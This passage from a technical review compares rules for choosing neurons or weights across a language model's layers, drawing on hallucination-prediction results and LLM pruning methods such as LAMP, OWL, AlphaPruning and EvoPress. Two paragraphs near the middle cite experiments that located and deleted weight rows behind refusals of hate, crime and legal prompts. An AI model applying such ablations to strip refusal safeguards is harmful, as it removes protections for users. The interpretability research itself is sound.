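Derogar Odolou and colleagues measure AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher risk score to a random question the model gets wrong than to a random question it gets right. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. AUROC starts low when only early layers are available, rises as middle layers are added and then levels off. The three rules performed similarly, even at the midpoint, where the fixed rule used half as many neurons. The researchers plot the curves without listing the values, so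 there could still be a small but consistent difference between the rules.

Their control groups suggest that this was an easy test for any rule. The table gives AUROC for sets with as many neurons as the residual stream has channels, and compares them with a classifier that reads the final-layer stream directly.

| Input to the classifier | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
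| Highest-scoring neurons, global ranking | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons from all layers (average of 50 draws) | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Variable neurons with low scores | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Lowest-scoring neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Final-layer residual stream | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

The random draws, which approximate an equal budget without using scores, slightly outperformed the global ranking in all three models. Thousands of neurons apparently contain so much overlapping information that neither the score nor the budget matters much, unless the set consists of the least informative neurons.

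The choice of neurons matters more in small sets. Derogar Odolou and colleagues compared the top 4 to 256 neurons with 250 layer-matched random sets. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average at every size and in every model, by the widest margin in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, the advantage lasted up to 64 neurons in Mistral and 128 in Llama, and never appeared in Qwen. Because the random sets were layer-matched, these controls don't test the allocation across layers. The comparison of the three rules mostly involved thousands of neurons, where the choice of neurons matters least.

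On TriviaQA, a classifier using only 16 selected neurons outperformed one using the final-layer residual stream. An equal budget can't produce a set that small in a 32-layer model, because even one neuron per layer gives 32.

Excluding late layers is a simple form of unequal budget in which those layers get no places and the remaining neurons are ranked globally. It gave the best linear classifier in five of the six cases described earlier. In a second test, the researchers used data to choose the cutoff for each model. They found the layer whose residual stream best predicted false answers, excluded all later layers and selected the same total number of neurons from the rest. They repeated this with the layer whose MLP output predicted best. The table gives AUROC for a small neural network trained on each selection.

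| Question set and model | All layers | Cutoff from residual stream | Cutoff from MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 0.843 | 0.828 | 0.828 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.850 |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 0.830 | 0.821 | 0.835 |
| TruthfulQA, Mistral | 0.769 | 0.754 | 0.762 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen | 0.701 | 0.740 | 0.732 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama | 0.761 | 0.776 | 0.782 |

Both cutoffs helped Qwen on both question sets and hurt Mistral on both. Qwen's selected neurons cluster most tightly in the upper layers of any model's, so it may have had the most to gain from a limit. On TruthfulQA, only Qwen's gains exceed the typical variation between test folds.

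All these results concern prediction. A classifier needs only one copy of a piece of information, whereas an experimenter who wants to remove a behaviour may have to ablate every copy. Neurons chosen by two different rules could therefore predict false answers equally well but have very different effects when ablated.

### Unequal budgets in pruning

Pruning researchers have compared budget rules far more often. They usually work with sparsity, the share of weights deleted. Sun and colleagues applied the same sparsity to every linear layer when they tested Wanda. At 50% sparsity, the largest models' mean accuracy on seven tasks barely fell, from 66.97% to 66.67% in LLaMA-65B and from 67.08% to 67.03% in LLaMA-2-70B.

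Equal budgets work poorly at higher sparsity. In *AlphaPruning*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used Wanda scores to remove 70% of the weights in every layer of LLaMA-7B, which raised its perplexity on WikiText-2 from 5.68 to 85.77.

Researchers working on image classifiers had already looked for better budgets. Lee, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning*, introduced LAMP, a score that sets the budgets through a single global ranking. It sorts the weights in a layer from smallest to largest and gives weight u the score

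S(u) = W(u)² / Σᵥ₌ᵤ… W(v)²

where the sum covers that weight and all larger ones in its layer. For weights of size 1, 2 and 3, the scores are 1/14, 4/13 and 1. If every weight in the layer were ten times larger, the scores would be the same.

The denominator of the LAMP score represents the weights that remain after all the smaller ones are deleted. Lee and colleagues based it on an upper limit they derived for how much pruning one layer can change the network's output. For a given network, that limit depends only on the size of the deleted weights relative to the layer's total. LAMP updates the total as it deletes weights, which is similar to recomputing scores between rounds to prevent layer collapse.

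LAMP outperformed equal sparsity and a global ranking by weight size in all of its paper's main tests. When LAMP pruned the image classifier EfficientNet-B0 to 1.44% of its weights, the network reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, compared with 77.8% for a rule that set budgets from each layer's dimensions. At extreme sparsity, LAMP left a similar number of weights in every layer. The percentages left are therefore very unequal in an image classifier, whose layers differ greatly in size, but would be nearly equal in a typical language model.

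### Setting budgets from the shape of the weights

For language models, Yin and colleagues developed Outlier Weighed Layerwise sparsity (OWL), which deletes fewer weights from layers with more unusually large activations. AlphaPruning needs no activations. It sets budgets using only the weights, in five steps:

1. For each weight matrix W, calculate the eigenvalues of WᵀW. These are the squares of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions.
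2. Measure how quickly the distribution of large eigenvalues tails off. If k eigenvalues λᵢ lie above a threshold λ₀, the tail exponent is α = 1 + k / Σᵢ ln(λᵢ/λ₀). A low value means a heavy tail, with some eigenvalues far above the threshold.
3. Average the exponents of all the matrices in a layer to get one number, qₗ.
4. Convert each layer's average into a sparsity, with the formula below.
5. Delete the lowest-scoring weights in each layer up to that sparsity, using any pruning score.

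The conversion is a straight line between the layers with the lowest and highest averages:

sparsityₗ = η · [s₁ + (s₂ − s₁) · (qₗ − q_min) / (q_max − q_min)]

The researcher chooses s₁ and s₂ to control how unequal the budgets are, then sets η so that the whole model reaches the target. For example, with three layers of equal size, averages of 2, 3 and 4, s₁ = 0.8 and s₂ = 1.2, the expression in square brackets gives 0.8, 1 and 1.2. A target of 70% then requires η = 0.7, which gives sparsities of 56%, 70% and 84%.

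Lu and colleagues base this rule on a theory that links heavy tails to useful correlations learned in training. Layers with light tails look more like their random starting point, so the rule deletes more of their weights. In LLaMA-7B, the exponent is lower in shallow layers than in deep ones, so shallow layers keep more of their weights.

The choice of measure matters as much as the decision to use unequal budgets. When Lu and colleagues put other measures through the same conversion for LLaMA-7B at 70%, with Wanda scores choosing the weights within each layer, perplexity ranged widely:

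| Basis for the budgets | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Tail exponent | 23.86 |
| Sum of squared weights | 59.82 |
| Equal sparsity | 85.77 |
| Square of the largest singular value | 246.84 |

Both alternatives measure the scale of the weights, and one did much more damage than equal budgets. Replacing equal budgets because layers differ can therefore make the selection worse if the new method measures the wrong difference between layers.

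### Searching for budgets by experiment

EvoPress searches for an allocation instead of scoring layers. When pruning weights, it starts from equal sparsity and makes several copies of the current allocation. In each copy, it raises the sparsity of some weight matrices and lowers that of others, keeping the total the same. It then keeps whichever version has outputs closest to the intact model's, measured by KL divergence, and repeats the process. Sieberling and colleagues report that a full search on a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters takes a few hours on one graphics card.

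The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 at 70% sparsity. SparseGPT is a pruning method that also adjusts the remaining weights. The two groups used different test settings, so values are comparable only within a row.

| Model and pruning method | Intact | Equal | OWL | AlphaPruning | EvoPress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, Wanda | 5.68 | 85.77 | 24.57 | 23.86 | – |
| LLaMA-65B, Wanda | 3.56 | 15.17 | 8.61 | 7.86 | – |
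| LLaMA-2-70B, Wanda | 3.12 | 10.56 | 8.52 | 7.83 | – |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, SparseGPT | 4.82 | 23.08 | 17.22 | – | 14.42 |
| Llama-3-8B, SparseGPT | 5.54 | 85.84 | 48.07 | – | 28.76 |
| Phi-3-Medium (14B), SparseGPT | 4.02 | 16.66 | 15.66 | – | 13.83 |

Unequal budgets did better than equal ones in every row, but no pruned model came close to its original perplexity. On Llama-3-8B, average accuracy on standard tasks was 68.6% before pruning, 44.1% after pruning with equal sparsity, and 50.8% after pruning with EvoPress. AlphaPruning helped less on this model, reducing Wanda's perplexity only from 126.57 to 101.73.

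The benefit of unequal budgets nearly disappears if the model is retrained after pruning. For LLaMA-7B pruned to 70% sparsity with SparseGPT, perplexity was 26.30 with equal budgets and 18.54 with AlphaPruning's unequal ones. After light fine-tuning, the figures were 11.21 and 10.95. Neuron ablation experiments don't retrain the model, so the gap before fine-tuning is more relevant to interpretability.

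Sieberling and colleagues also tested a rule for quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits. The rule tries to minimise the sum of the layers' errors, where each error is the relative change in that layer's own output. At an average of 3 bits, it gave higher perplexity than equal precision in all three models. On Llama-3-8B, perplexity was 29.00 with the rule, 12.19 with equal precision and 7.49 with EvoPress, although average task accuracy was slightly higher with the rule than with equal precision. The rule resembles the equal-effect rule, but it measures effects on each layer's output instead of the model's, and it assumes that those effects add up. Either difference could explain why it did worse on perplexity.

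### What carries over to neuron selection

Pruning research provides strong evidence that layers tolerate different amounts of deletion and that unequal budgets can exploit the difference. It also shows that how many weights to remove from each layer can be decided separately from which ones to remove. OWL and AlphaPruning set the layer budgets, and a different score then ranks the weights within each layer. A neuron study could likewise rank neurons within each layer and use unequal budgets.

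The budgets themselves are much harder to carry over from pruning to interpretability, because pruning removes the least important units while interpretability studies select the most important. The two therefore depend on different parts of each layer's score distribution. A model at 70% sparsity keeps 30% of its weights, whereas a neuron study may select less than 1% of the neurons.

Suppose layer X has neurons with effects of 20, 0, 0 and 0, and layer Y has neurons with effects of 5, 5, 5 and 5. A pruner keeping four neurons should keep one from X and three from Y. A researcher looking for the single most important neuron should take it from X. Scaling the pruner's budget down to one neuron would instead select from Y, because Y has more neurons worth keeping.

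Pruning also usually aims to protect general language ability, while a neuron study looks for a particular behaviour. In the refusal experiments of Eswar and colleagues, the rows most important for general language were disproportionately in the MLP output matrices, while the refusal rows were slightly overrepresented in the two matrices that feed MLP neurons. A budget designed to preserve perplexity could therefore steer a search for refusal rows to the wrong part of each layer.

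Behaviours also differ in how many units they require in total. Eswar and colleagues found that their best settings deleted 1% to 2% of rows for hate and crime, but 5% to 15% for legal prompts. The share of rows whose percentile changed strongly between harmful and harmless prompts was highest for hate and lowest for legal. Researchers could check this share before any ablation to estimate how many rows to select.

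Even within compression, the best layer budgets depend on the method. EvoPress deleted relatively few weights from the first layers, but when it quantized Llama-3.1-8B, storing the weights less precisely, it compressed the first layer more than any other. If pruning and quantization call for opposite treatment of the same part of a network, there is little reason to expect budgets from weight pruning to suit neuron ablation without a new test.

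Sieberling and colleagues found a depth bias in pruning that resembles the one in neuron rankings. Most scores that researchers use to choose whole layers for removal favour deeper layers, so they lead to very similar choices. Sieberling and colleagues warn that this agreement may reflect the scores more than the models. If several importance scores agree on where the important neurons are, that agreement could be misleading for the same reason.

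### Minimum quotas

A compromise between equal budgets and a global ranking guarantees every layer a small quota and fills the remaining places from one global list. If we select six neurons from the second invented network with a quota of one per layer, the three guaranteed neurons contribute 11, and the next three on the global list add 8, 7 and 1. The total is 27, the best possible, compared with 21 when each layer gets two neurons.

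The compromise does less well when the scores are wrong. In the first invented network, the guaranteed places capture 5, 4 and 3, but the other three places all go to layer 3 because of its inflated scores. The total is 17, the same as for a global selection of six, while selecting two neurons per layer captures 19. A minimum quota ensures that no layer is left out, but the remaining places still depend on scores being comparable across layers.

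A larger quota protects each layer more but leaves fewer places to the global list. In a 36-layer model with 180 places, a quota of one per layer leaves 144 places to the global list, and a quota of four leaves only 36. A researcher who trusts comparisons of scores across layers would choose a small quota, and one who doesn't would choose a quota close to the equal budget of five.

Researchers have tested related designs in image classifiers. Uniform+, as Lee and colleagues call it, applies equal sparsity but leaves the first convolutional layer unpruned and keeps at least 20% of the weights in the last fully connected layer. It generally performed better than plain equal sparsity. LAMP always keeps at least one weight in every layer, because each layer's largest weight gets the highest possible score, 1.

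LAMP's guarantee is less useful for selecting the top neurons. In the second network, its formula gives the strongest neuron in every layer a score of 1. The second-strongest neuron scores 0.5 in layers 1 and 2 but only 0.44 in layer 3, even though its effect there is eight times larger. The top six neurons are therefore two from each layer, and their effects total 21, the same as under an equal budget.

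None of the neuron studies described here tests giving each layer a minimum quota and filling the rest of the budget from a global ranking. The closest designs set the budgets of some layers to zero. Shilov and colleagues excluded the last two layers by hand. Derogar Odolou and colleagues tried several depth cutoffs and, unlike Shilov and colleagues, compared the results with a selection from all layers.

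### Budgets from measured ablation

Another option is to ablate each layer and give more places to the layers with larger effects. Kim and colleagues' Shortened Llama uses the same first step to choose whole layers to delete. It removes one layer at a time, measures perplexity and then deletes the layers whose removal raised perplexity least. Sieberling and colleagues tested this method and three others based on layer scores on Mistral-7B, and all four failed once they had removed more than 31.25% of the model. EvoPress produced working versions with half the model removed, so the damage from removing single layers poorly predicted the damage from removing many together.

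A layer's total effect is also the wrong basis for its neuron budget, because it doesn't show how the effect is spread across neurons. Suppose one neuron produces a layer's whole effect, while in another layer ten thousand neurons share an equally large effect evenly. The first layer needs a budget of one neuron, and in the second there may be no neuron worth including, but budgets proportional to total effect would give both layers the same number.

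The equal-effect rule requires knowing the effect of the next neurons in each layer. A researcher could estimate this by ranking neurons within each layer, ablating the next five in one layer at a time, and selecting the group with the largest measured effect. Repeating this until enough neurons are selected would approximate the rule without comparing scores between layers. In Qwen3-4B, choosing 180 MLP neurons would take 36 rounds of 36 ablations, or 1,296 in total, compared with about 350,000 to ablate every MLP neuron separately.

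EvoPress is the nearest tested counterpart in pruning, since it also chooses budgets by their measured effect on the whole model. No neuron study described here has tried the group-by-group version. Redundancy could distort its results, as it does when single neurons are ablated. The researcher would also have to measure effects on the behaviour under study. If they measured only the total loss, the procedure would give the most places to layers where ablation damages the model's performance in general.
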